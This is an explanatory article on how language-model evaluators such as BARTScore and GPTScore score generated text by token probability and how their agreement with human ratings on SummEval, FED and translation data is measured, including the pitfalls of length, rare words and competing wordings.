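# GPTScore, PandaLM and Other Language-Model Evaluators: How They Score Generated Text and How Far They Match Human Judgement

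## What a text evaluator does and how it is checked against people

A language-model evaluator is a program that uses a language model to judge the quality of a text, usually one that another language model wrote. Researchers use these evaluators to compare summarisers, translation systems and chatbots, and developers use them to pick the best of several candidate answers. Human judgement remains the standard, but having people rate thousands of outputs is slow and expensive. GPTScore, G-Eval and PandaLM are early evaluators, all from 2023, and each uses a language model in a different way to produce its judgement.

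An answer key is enough to mark a multiple-choice test but not a news summary, because many different summaries of one article would do, and a summary can be good in one respect and bad in another. For example, one article in the test set SummEval is about a soldier of the Queen's Guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace while a tourist filmed him. A summarisation system wrote that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The statement is in good English but makes no sense, and three experts gave the summary an average of 4.7 out of 5 for fluency and 2.0 for factual consistency. Evaluation papers call qualities such as fluency and factual consistency aspects, and many evaluators score one aspect at a time.

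For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) took 100 articles from the CNN/DailyMail news collection and the summaries that 16 systems had produced for them. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences build into an organised whole), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (whether the individual sentences are well written) and relevance (whether the summary picks out the important content).

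FED, introduced in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), is a comparable set for conversation. It contains 124 dialogues: 40 between a person and the chatbot Meena, 44 between a person and Mitsuku, another chatbot, and 40 between two people. Five crowd workers judged each dialogue on eighteen qualities and gave an overall impression. Eight of the qualities apply to a single reply (e.g. interesting, relevant, fluent) and ten to the whole conversation (e.g. coherent, likeable, inquisitive).

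Before language models could evaluate text, researchers usually counted shared words instead. *ROUGE* (2004) counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words), longer word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with human-written summaries. Oliva, Correia and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (2025) that a correct paraphrase therefore gets a low score if it uses different words. The manhole sentence would get a high score because it shares nearly all its words with a true one. On SummEval, the variant ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with the experts' ratings of coherence. ROUGE-3 reached 0.71 on consistency, but Fabbri and colleagues suspect this is because most of the systems copied heavily from the article. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), Deutsch, Dror and Roth found that ROUGE's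 correlation with human judgements was near zero when they looked only at pairs of systems with close automatic scores, which researchers commonly have to compare.

### Tokens, log-likelihood and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns every possible next token a conditional probability, meaning the probability of that token given everything before it. In the example that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use, the words "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" make "blue" or "clear" likely and "refrigerator" very unlikely. The probability of a whole text h, with tokens h₁ to hₘ, after some preceding material x is the product of these conditional probabilities:

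p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂ | h₁, x) × … × p(hₘ | h₁ … hₘ₋₁, x)

For an evaluator, x might be a news article with an instruction to summarise it, and h the summary.

A product of hundreds of numbers below 1 soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead. The sum of the log-probabilities is the log-likelihood of the text. It is never above zero, and the closer it lies to zero, the more probable the text. Since each further token can only lower the sum, a comparison between texts of different lengths normally uses the average per token. Perplexity is the same average with its sign reversed and the logarithm undone:

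perplexity = exp(−log-likelihood / m)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, so the log-likelihood is −4.16, the average per token is −1.39 and the perplexity is 4. A model guessing among four equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. Low perplexity thus means predictable text. A likelihood score measures quality only to the extent that predictable text is also good text, which has to be tested empirically.

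### Ways of getting a judgement

A likelihood score for the manhole summary is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens, given the article and an instruction such as "write a factually consistent summary". *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. A prompted judge, as in G-Eval, is a general language model that receives the article, the summary and a plain-language request, for example to rate consistency from 1 to 5, and produces a grade. A fine-tuned judge, such as PandaLM, is a language model, usually a small one, trained further on many examples of judgements. It would return a verdict on the manhole summary in the form it learned from those examples.

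*LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field in much the same way. The categories are partly conventional, though. *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) classifies GPTScore as a prompting method because it too puts an instruction in front of the text.

Evaluators also differ in what they return. In pointwise grading, the evaluator scores the manhole summary on its own, giving it, for example, a 2 for consistency. In pairwise selection, it compares the summary with another of the same article and picks the better one or declares a tie. Choosing between two texts is often easier than grading one, but it provides less information because the better text may still be bad. Grades can be compared across any number of texts, but a coarse scale produces many ties.

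Evaluators also differ in whether they have a reference, a text taken to be good and usually written by a person. Without one, an evaluator judges a summary against the article alone or, for fluency, judges the summary by itself. References are sometimes a poor basis for scoring. The SummEval experts also rated the reference summaries that came with the news collection, giving them 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance. LEAD-3, a standard baseline that copies the opening of the article, received 4.16 and 4.14. Many of the references were bullet points strung together, some with click-bait for other stories still attached, so an evaluator that rewards closeness to them rewards the wrong qualities.

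### Correlation with human ratings

Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluator. Researchers collect human ratings for a set of texts, run the evaluator on the same texts and measure how well the two sets of scores match. For likelihood scores they have to use a correlation, because a log-probability of −1.3 and a rating of 4 are on different scales.

Pearson's r measures how close the paired numbers come to lying on a straight line. Spearman's ρ uses only the order. It replaces each number by its rank and, when there are no ties, equals

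ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n the number of texts. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Take three summaries of one article:

| Summary | Human rating | Likelihood score | Human rank | Score rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 5 | −1.3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The evaluator ranked the worst summary correctly but swapped the two better ones. Kendall's τ, also common in this literature, is the number of pairs of texts that the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs (variants correct for ties). Here τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Pearson's r for the same six numbers is 0.79. An evaluator with 0.79 in one paper may therefore be no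 better than an evaluator with 0.33 in another if the papers report different coefficients.

None of these coefficients changes if the evaluator takes the same number of points off every text, so they can hide a large gap between its scores and human ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared prompted judges with human markers on 977 exam essays, scored from 0 to 1000. One judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and another 189 below. Such an offset may not matter for ranking essays, but it does matter for deciding who passes.

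### Agreement on choices and labels

When an evaluator picks an option or assigns a label, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the evaluator and a person give the same answer. Accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If 90 of 100 summaries are consistent with their articles, a program that always outputs "consistent" has 90% accuracy but misses all 10 inconsistent summaries.

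F1 guards against this. For a given label, precision is how often the evaluator is right when it uses the label, recall is the share of true cases it finds, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The lazy program has an F1 of 0.95 for "consistent" and 0 for "inconsistent". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, here 0.47, so rare and common labels count equally. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, ranks the models by macro-F1 on each criterion separately.

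Cohen's kappa deals with the same problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. For the lazy program it is 90%, the same as the observed agreement, so κ is 0. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, a prompted judge and six human annotators gave the same label to 86.7% of responses. Their κ was 0.71, which implies chance agreement of about 54%.

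On a graded scale, unweighted kappa treats a 4 against a 5 and a 1 against a 5 as equal disagreements. Quadratic weighting makes the penalty grow with the square of the distance, which can change the result substantially. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a judge that matched the human label exactly on 66.7% of items on a five-level scale, with a weighted κ of 0.84. The exact-match rate is more relevant for a reader who needs exact grades.

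*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) rejects kappa in favour of Scott's π, a similar measure that estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled labels. In the study, language models marked short answers to trivia questions, a task on which people agree almost perfectly. The small model Llama-3 8B agreed with the human marks well over 80% of the time, yet its π was 0.59. Some weak markers still ranked models very well. A program that only checked whether the reference answer occurred in the response had a π of 0.64, but its mistakes were consistent enough that it put nine models in almost the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99.

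All of these measures treat the human verdict as correct, but people also disagree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA*, two annotators matched on 88.9% of items, with a κ of 0.76, so the judge's 0.71 was not far below what a second person would have achieved. For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that can handle more than two raters and graded scales. Their experts reached only 0.41 at first, and 0.71 after a second round in which they could see one another's scores and revisit large disagreements. The crowd workers reached 0.49, but their average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings. An evaluator that agreed well with one group could therefore hardly have agreed well with the other.

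The FED annotators agreed more closely. For the overall impression of a single reply, individual ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the group average. In the same paper, Mehri and Eskenazi proposed an automatic score based on the probability that a dialogue model would answer a reply with a remark such as "Wow! Very interesting". Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.21.

### One source at a time, or the whole dataset

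A correlation also depends on which texts go into it together. With several summaries for each of many articles, one can compute a coefficient for each article separately and average the results, or pool all the summaries and compute a single coefficient. With g for the chosen coefficient and n articles:

per source: (1/n) × Σ g(scores for article i, human ratings for article i)

whole dataset: g(all scores, all human ratings)

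The per-source and pooled correlations can even have opposite signs. Suppose the summaries of article A have human ratings of 5 and 4 and evaluator scores of −1.0 and −0.9, and those of article B have ratings of 2 and 1 and scores of −2.0 and −1.9. Within each article, the evaluator scores the worse summary higher, so the per-source Spearman correlation is −1. When all four summaries are pooled, the correlation is 0.6, because the evaluator correctly scores both of A's summaries above both of B's.

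A milder version of this effect occurs in real data. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade four candidate answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Across all the answers, the grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average lowered the correlation to 0.27, because 74% of the variation in the grades and 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. Choosing the answer with the highest grade achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. The reference scores came with the data, so the exact figures may not hold for new human ratings, but the mechanism is the same as in the four-summary example.

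Fu and colleagues followed earlier papers in using per-source correlation for summarisation and translation but whole-dataset correlation for dialogue, so GPTScore's figures on SummEval and FED measure different things. A third option, system-level correlation, averages each system's scores over all articles and then correlates the averages. The ROUGE figures for SummEval are system-level correlations across just 16 systems.

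Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, combined four such groupings with the three coefficients and applied the resulting twelve measures to 32 evaluators. On SummEval, no two measures ranked the evaluators identically. Pooled Pearson correlation was the best at distinguishing between evaluators and ranked them most consistently across two halves of the data. This is a reason to trust its precision, but Landesberg's result shows that it can measure the wrong quantity precisely. Choosing the best of several summaries of one article requires the per-source correlation, while comparing summarisation systems requires the system-level one.

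## Scoring a text by its own probability: BARTScore and GPTScore

A summarisation model writes by choosing among the most likely next tokens. Given an article and an existing summary, the same model can instead compute the probability of each token in that summary. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) uses these probabilities to evaluate summaries, assuming that the model is more likely to generate a good summary of an article than a bad one.

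Earlier evaluators such as BERTScore ran texts through a neural language model and compared the model's internal representations of the words with those of a reference. They did not use the layer that predicts words, although the model was trained to predict them. BARTScore uses that layer and needs no human ratings.

The model behind it is BART, which has an encoder that processes a whole input text and a decoder that generates an output text token by token. In its original training it learned to restore damaged text. With x for the input and y₁ to yₘ for the tokens of the text under evaluation, the score is

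BARTScore = Σₜ wₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

The weights wₜ can make some tokens count more than others. Yuan and colleagues tried ignoring very common words and giving rare words extra weight, but neither did better than equal weights. If every token has weight 1/m, the score is the average log-probability per token. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) presents the score in this form.

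Lu and colleagues also show what the score does with a bad translation from Chinese. The reference is "Mike goes to the bookstore with my friend on Thursday", and they repair the translation step by step:

| Translation | BARTScore |
|---|---|
| Jerry went to the bookstore happily with friend Friday | −3.81 |
| Mike went to the bookstore happily with friend Friday | −2.85 |
| Mike went to the bookstore with friend Friday | −1.89 |
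| Mike went to the bookstore with my friend Thursday | −1.24 |

"Jerry" has a log-probability of −15.90, or a chance of about one in eight million. Replacing it with "Mike", which has a log-probability of −4.44, raises the sentence's average by 0.96. Deleting "happily" raises it by another 0.96. Most readers would probably mind the wrong name more than the invented adverb, but both errors lower the score by the same amount.

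The repairs are part of an extension that Lu and colleagues call BARTScore++. A program finds the least probable token, tries deleting it, replacing it or inserting something, keeps the version with the highest BARTScore, and repeats. The final score weights the repaired errors separately from the remaining imperfections. On translations into English from five widely used languages, the extension raised the average Kendall correlation with human judgements only slightly, from 0.107 to 0.115, and on SummEval the correlation for coherence stayed at 0.447.

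### Directions and fine-tuned versions

BARTScore can use any two texts as x and y, so its user has to choose a direction. Yuan and colleagues use the probability of a summary given its article to measure factual consistency, coherence and fluency. The probability of the summary given a reference falls when the summary contains something that the reference lacks. The reverse, the probability of the reference given the summary, falls when the summary leaves something out. The score of a translation of the bookstore sentence that omitted Thursday would therefore drop more in this direction than in the other. For translation, Yuan and colleagues average the two directions.

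BARTScore also tests two fine-tuned versions of BART. The first was trained to summarise news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection. The second started from the first and was trained further on 30,000 paraphrase pairs, which took less than an hour on two graphics cards. Their training made them better at writing the kind of text they had to score, but it included no examples of judgements, so neither is a fine-tuned judge like PandaLM.

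The Spearman correlations with the expert ratings in SummEval were:

| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| BARTScore | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| BARTScore, tuned on news summaries | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| BARTScore, tuned on summaries and paraphrases | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

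Plain BARTScore did worse than ROUGE-1 on relevance. On coherence, fine-tuning on summaries made more difference than switching from BERTScore to BARTScore. However, SummEval's articles come from the same news collection as the fine-tuning data, which favours the tuned version. On Newsroom, which has 60 articles and seven summarisation systems, the same tuning lowered the correlation for coherence from 0.68 to 0.65. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the seven systems differ so plainly in quality that the untuned model already ranked them well. The mismatch between training and test data could be another reason.

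Tests of factual accuracy gave more extreme results. In one test of 373 source sentences, each paired with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence, BARTScore gave the correct one the higher score in 68% of cases without tuning and 84% after tuning on news summaries, which matched human accuracy. The extra training on paraphrases lowered this to 79%, presumably because a summary is not a paraphrase of its article. On 239 summaries from another news collection, XSUM, even the version tuned on news summaries had a Pearson correlation of only 0.18 with human judgements of factuality, and the plain version had 0.01. Another BART model had generated those summaries, and BARTScore may well assign high probability to the same errors that model made, though Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

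BARTScore used no human ratings, but for translation into English from seven languages it came close to COMET and BLEURT, two evaluators trained on such ratings. The version with both rounds of tuning had an average Kendall correlation of 0.331, compared with 0.339 for COMET and 0.325 for BLEURT.

Yuan and colleagues also tried adding a short phrase to the text, for example "in short" before a summary. Putting "such as" before the text raised the correlation with human judgement for German–English translation from 0.205 to 0.238. For summaries, they averaged the scores over 70 phrases. Nearly all the phrases improved the scores for content, but only a few improved those for factuality, and the correlation for coherence on SummEval fell from 0.45 to 0.41.

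BARTScore was also worse at ranking systems that copy sentences from the article than at ranking systems that write their own. It has no way to specify which aspect of quality to score, so a summary gets the same score, its probability given the article, for consistency, coherence and fluency.

### GPTScore step by step

Fu and colleagues kept the formula but replaced BART with a range of general language models, many of which could follow instructions. This allowed them to name the aspect in the prompt. The score of a text h is

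GPTScore(h | d, a, S) = Σₜ wₜ log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, T(d, a, S))

Here d is a description of the task, a is the definition of the aspect and S is the source or reference. T is a template that combines the three into a prompt.

Take the fluency of a news summary. The task is to summarise an article, and the definition of the aspect is the question "Is the generated text well-written and grammatical?" The template turns both into an instruction, adds the article and appends the finished summary:

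> Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text: {article} Tl;dr {summary}

"Tl;dr", short for "too long; didn't read", often introduces a summary online. The model processes the instruction, the article and the summary in one pass. The program then discards the probabilities of the instruction and the article and adds up the logarithms of the summary tokens' probabilities, giving each the same weight. A weight of 1 gives the summary's log-likelihood, and a weight of 1/m, where m is the number of tokens in the summary, gives the average per token.

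For coherence, the prompt instead uses the phrase "a coherent summary", and for consistency it uses "factually consistent summary". These prompts don't include the definition of the quality being scored, so one to three words placed before an article of several hundred words have to convey it.

A small example with invented probabilities shows how the sum behaves. Suppose that two systems summarise the story of the guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace in four tokens each:

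| Summary | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard fell outside palace | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −2.48 |
| Guard fell inside palace | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −4.42 |

The log probabilities of the four tokens in the true summary are −0.51, −0.69, −0.36 and −0.92. In the false summary, the third is −2.30 and the others are the same, so one unlikely token accounts for the whole difference in score. (With a real model, the fourth probability would change too, because it depends on the word before it.) Here the unlikely token is an error, but "outwith", a Scottish word for "outside", might be just as improbable and would lower the score of a true summary by as much.

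### The experiment and its results

Fu and colleagues tested 19 models, from a FLAN-T5 with 80 million parameters to two versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Those two, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003, sometimes produced widely different results despite their equal size. The models scored texts from four tasks: summarisation, translation, dialogue and data-to-text (turning a table of facts into sentences). They count 22 aspects of quality and 37 datasets, but the datasets come from nine collections, each counted once for every aspect that people had rated in it. Because GPT-3 was expensive to run, they used random samples of the data.

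Fu and colleagues tested three conditions. In the plain condition, the model received the source and the text without an instruction. The second added an instruction naming the aspect to be scored, and the third also added a few worked examples. The summarisation results cover only the first two. For dialogue, they scored the probability of the answer "Yes" to a question about the conversation, which is the probability of a verdict rather than of the text.

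They report correlations multiplied by 100, so 40 stands for 0.40. On their sample of SummEval, the Spearman correlations were:

| Evaluator | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| BARTScore | 30.8 | 24.6 | 28.9 |
| BARTScore, tuned on news summaries | 35.8 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| GPTScore, plain, average of 19 models | 40.4 | 35.8 | 31.3 |
| GPTScore with instruction, average of 19 models | 41.4 | 37.2 | 32.2 |

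On coherence, BARTScore had 29.7 without tuning and 42.5 with it, while the GPTScore average rose from 38.0 to 40.2 with the instruction. The average GPTScore model was well ahead of ROUGE and plain BARTScore, but it beat the tuned BARTScore only on consistency. Some models did better than the average, including FLAN-T5-large (770 million parameters), which reached 45.1 on coherence, 42.5 on consistency, 41.6 on fluency and 35.3 on relevance.

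Larger models did not always match human judgement better. From the OPT model with 350 million parameters to the one with 6.7 billion, the correlation rose from 35.5 to 45.7 for consistency but fell slightly for coherence, from 37.6 to 36.8.

GPTScore adds an instruction to BARTScore's method, which raised correlations with human ratings on SummEval by between 0.9 and 2.2 points. Without the instruction, the prompt names no aspect, so a model gives each summary the same score for coherence and consistency. That score already had average correlations of 38.0 with the coherence ratings and 40.4 with the consistency ratings. Most of GPTScore's agreement with people therefore came from the general probability of the summary, and little from the definition of the aspect.

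The gain from adding the instruction was also inconsistent. With the GPT-3 model text-curie-001, the instruction lowered the correlation for coherence from 41.3 to 40.8. On Newsroom, the average over all models was 71.5 for coherence and 69.4 for relevance, with or without the instruction. Fu and colleagues mark many of the improvements as statistically significant, including a rise from 35.0 to 35.2, which may be real but too small to matter to anyone choosing an evaluator.

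The translations were from Chinese into English. Because the source was in another language, the prompts treated the task as paraphrasing. One, for example, asked the model to rewrite the reference "with its core information and consistent facts" and continued with the translation. For what the paper calls accuracy, meaning that nothing is missing or wrong, the average correlation was 27.4 in the plain condition, 27.8 with an instruction, and 29.7 with both an instruction and examples. BARTScore with both rounds of tuning had 31.0. For fluency, the averages in the same three conditions were 10.2, 11.1 and 16.0. The gain was larger, but even 16.0 is too weak to rank translations of a sentence with any confidence.

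Fu and colleagues also varied the number of examples for the five GPT-3 models. Averaged over the five, the correlations for accuracy were:

| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 27.1 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

One or two examples did not help, and the smallest model did worse with them than with none. Fu and colleagues suggest that so few examples give a one-sided picture of the task. Four examples brought a gain of three points, and adding more made little further difference. But text-davinci-003 gained nothing from examples on accuracy, and text-davinci-001 kept improving on overall translation quality, from 37.7 with four examples to 39.1 with twelve.

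In the data-to-text results, the effect of adding instructions and examples depended on the test set. BAGEL contains short descriptions of restaurants in Cambridge, and SFRES contains similar descriptions for San Francisco. On BAGEL, the GPT-3 models' average correlation for naturalness rose from 21.7 to 26.5 with an instruction and to 36.9 with examples. On SFRES, their average for fluency fell from 31.2 to 30.9 with an instruction and to 26.1 with examples. BAGEL's texts have placeholders such as "X" instead of restaurant names. Examples would make this odd style more predictable to the model, which may explain part of the gain, but Fu and colleagues did not test this.

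### Access to token probabilities

GPTScore and BARTScore both require the probabilities that a model assigns to text the user supplies. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model by downloading and running it. Fourteen of the 19 models in the GPTScore experiment were open-weight. The other five were GPT-3 models, which ran on OpenAI's servers and which users could access only through the company's API.

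Many APIs return either no probabilities or only those of tokens the model has just generated. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), a study of AI agents, describes this restriction. Its main method also depends on scoring supplied tokens, so for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the researchers had to use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of an answer instead. The other closed models they tried either rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

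Even the probabilities of generated tokens are not widely available. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested one-token requests on all 813 endpoints of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities when asked. Presumably even fewer would return them for a supplied text.

By September 2026, access to log-probabilities had narrowed further among the best-known closed models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini models stopped doing so with Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's main models still returned them up to GPT-5.4, the newest that Hsiao tested. But in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer obtained them only after switching off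 the model's reasoning, and only for the text of the answer. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

In principle, a user could reconstruct a likelihood score from such an API by submitting the summary one token at a time and looking up the next token among the model's most likely continuations. This would take a separate request for every token. It would also miss the improbable tokens that the score mainly depends on, because commercial APIs often list no more than the 20 most likely tokens, as a survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) found. Such a list would include "Inside", with a probability of 0.1, but almost certainly not "Jerry", at one in eight million.

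*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions repeated sampling as another way around the restriction, which means having the model answer many times and counting the results. But this loses the main practical advantage of likelihood scores, which need only a single pass.

In practice, likelihood scoring at the end of 2026 is a method for open-weight models. Going by the 2023 results, this need not reduce accuracy much. On SummEval, FLAN-T5-large had a correlation of 45.1 for coherence and the GPT-3 model text-babbage-001 had 45.2. Common open-source programs for running open-weight models, including Hugging Face's and NVIDIA's, can return token probabilities. A hosted copy may still not return them, since OpenRouter did not pass them on for most of the open-weight models it served when *LLMbench* (2026) appeared. *LLMbench* also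 points out that models divide text into tokens differently, so an average of −1.2 per token from one model does not mean the same as −1.2 from another. All the texts in a comparison therefore need scores from the same model.

A user who wants a closed model as evaluator has to ask it for a written judgement instead, which can change the result. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, either ranking the options by the model's probabilities or reading its written answer. The open-weight model Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probability and 45.7% by written answer, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probability and 85.9% by written answer.

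## What text probability measures besides quality

A model's token probabilities depend on more than the quality of the text. A false or clumsy summary often gets a low likelihood score, but a dull text can score very well, and a good summary can score low because it is long, names an unusual person or puts a common idea in uncommon words.

### Length

Longer texts tend to have lower log-likelihoods, but averaging over the tokens can reverse the ranking. Suppose a model gives each of the four tokens in one summary a probability of 0.5, and each of the eight tokens in another a probability of 0.6:

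| Summary | Sum | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Four tokens at 0.5 | −2.77 | −0.69 |
| Eight tokens at 0.6 | −4.09 | −0.51 |

The short summary scores higher when log-probabilities are summed, but the long one scores higher when they are averaged. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes the same ambiguity for multiple-choice answers, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that choosing by the sum will often pick the shortest option.

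For GPTScore, Fu and colleagues specify only that tokens are weighted equally, which is true whether their log-probabilities are summed or averaged. Someone repeating the experiment on summaries of unequal length could therefore get a different ranking with the same model and prompt.

Averaging is also biased, because padding a summary with very predictable tokens can raise its score. Adding four tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, to the four-token summary lowers the sum to −3.19 but raises the average to −0.40, the best in the comparison.

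Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also favours words that a model splits into several tokens. Suppose one rare word is a single token with a probability of 0.01, and another is two tokens, the first with a probability of 0.01 and the second, which almost has to follow, with 0.99. The words are about equally rare, with log-probabilities of −4.61 and −4.62, but the average for the second is −2.31. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), a study of how models learn subject-verb agreement, found that after the early stages of training, two-token singular verbs always had a higher average than the one-token plural. The average could therefore no longer show whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability.

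*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* also gives the option of dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens. This treats the two rare words almost equally again if they are the same length, but it does not correct for padding.

Researchers still commonly average over tokens. *LUMOS* (2026) does so to reduce the bias towards shorter or longer answers, and *Inside-Out* (2025) defines both a raw and an averaged score. The choice of which tokens to average also matters. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) measures confidence as the average probability of an answer's tokens. In that study, four-fifths of the model's output was formatting and a more detailed version of the answer, so an average over the whole output would mostly have reflected those.

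### Rare words and names

In the bookstore translation that Lu and colleagues repaired, BART assigned the correct name "Mike" a probability of only about 1.2%, although the name was in its input. Once the other errors were gone, "Mike" was the least probable token in the sentence and made up about 30% of its total log-probability. This may be partly because "Mike" is the first word, and BART spreads probability over the many ways the sentence could start.

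A name that occurs in the source is much more probable than it would be without the source, but including it still lowers the text's probability. A summary that names the guard's regiment may therefore score lower than one that only mentions "a soldier", although many readers would find the name useful.

### Several wordings for the same content

A model divides its probability among all the ways of putting the same thing. Suppose a summary of the palace story begins "The guard", and the model gives the next word these invented probabilities:

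| Next word | Probability | True? |
|---|---|---|
| fainted | 0.30 | no |
| slipped | 0.25 | yes |
| fell | 0.20 | yes |
| tumbled | 0.15 | yes |

The model gives the true account a probability of 0.60 and the false one 0.30. But the 0.60 is split among three wordings, each less probable than "fainted", the only wording of the false account. Researchers call this surface-form competition.

Competition between equally good wordings lowers the scores of good texts, even when none of the wordings is false. If two synonyms are equally likely, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so using either one lowers the text's log-likelihood by at least 0.69. Ten such choices lower it by at least 6.9, while a formulaic text with one standard wording loses nothing. An evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all paraphrases to find the probability of the content, but a whole summary has too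 many to list.

### Bland replies

"That sounds great" fits thousands of conversations, so a model trained on conversations assigns it a high probability almost anywhere. A remark about the ending of a particular film fits very few, so its likelihood score will usually be lower, even though people tend to find it more interesting.

The FED results in the GPTScore paper fit this account. For single replies, the correlations with human ratings, again multiplied by 100, were:

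| Evaluator | Interesting | Specific | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 15.9 | 8.3 | 14.0 |
| BARTScore, tuned on news summaries | −3.3 | −7.9 | 17.2 |
| BARTScore, tuned on summaries and paraphrases | −10.1 | −16.2 | 28.4 |

With more tuning, BARTScore's scores matched human ratings more closely on fluency but less closely on whether a reply was interesting or specific. The tuned versions may have favoured smooth, predictable replies, though Fu and colleagues did not test that explanation. Training on news summaries also prepares a model poorly for scoring casual conversation. Using a prompted judge instead does not entirely remove the problem, since prompted judges also overrate predictable text.

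### Two failures on whole conversations

On FED's ten qualities for whole conversations and eight for single replies, the average correlations were:

| Evaluator | Whole conversations | Single replies |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 5.8 | 12.8 |
| BARTScore, tuned on news summaries | −8.5 | 5.7 |
| BARTScore, tuned on summaries and paraphrases | −14.0 | 7.7 |
| DynaEval, trained on dialogue | 39.8 | 25.6 |
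| GPTScore with text-curie-001 | 28.6 | 25.4 |
| GPTScore with text-davinci-001 | 54.3 | 38.3 |
| GPTScore with text-davinci-003 | 13.5 | 32.8 |

The two tuned versions of BARTScore had negative correlations on all ten qualities, but this is weak evidence that they gave higher scores to worse conversations. Fu and colleagues used samples of 100, and at that size chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations of about 0.20 or more in either direction. None of the twenty correlations was that large. The ratings for the ten qualities also came from the same conversations, so they are far from ten independent tests. It is safer to conclude that the tuned scores were useless for conversations.

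The second failure is harder to attribute to chance. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-003 on human feedback, yet its average correlation was 40.8 points below that of the equally large text-davinci-001 on whole conversations and 5.5 points below it on single replies. (The paper's text assigns these gaps to the wrong datasets.) For diversity, the correlation fell from 62.8 with text-davinci-001 to −6.6 with text-davinci-003. Fu and colleagues write that they cannot explain the drop until OpenAI discloses more about the model and its training.

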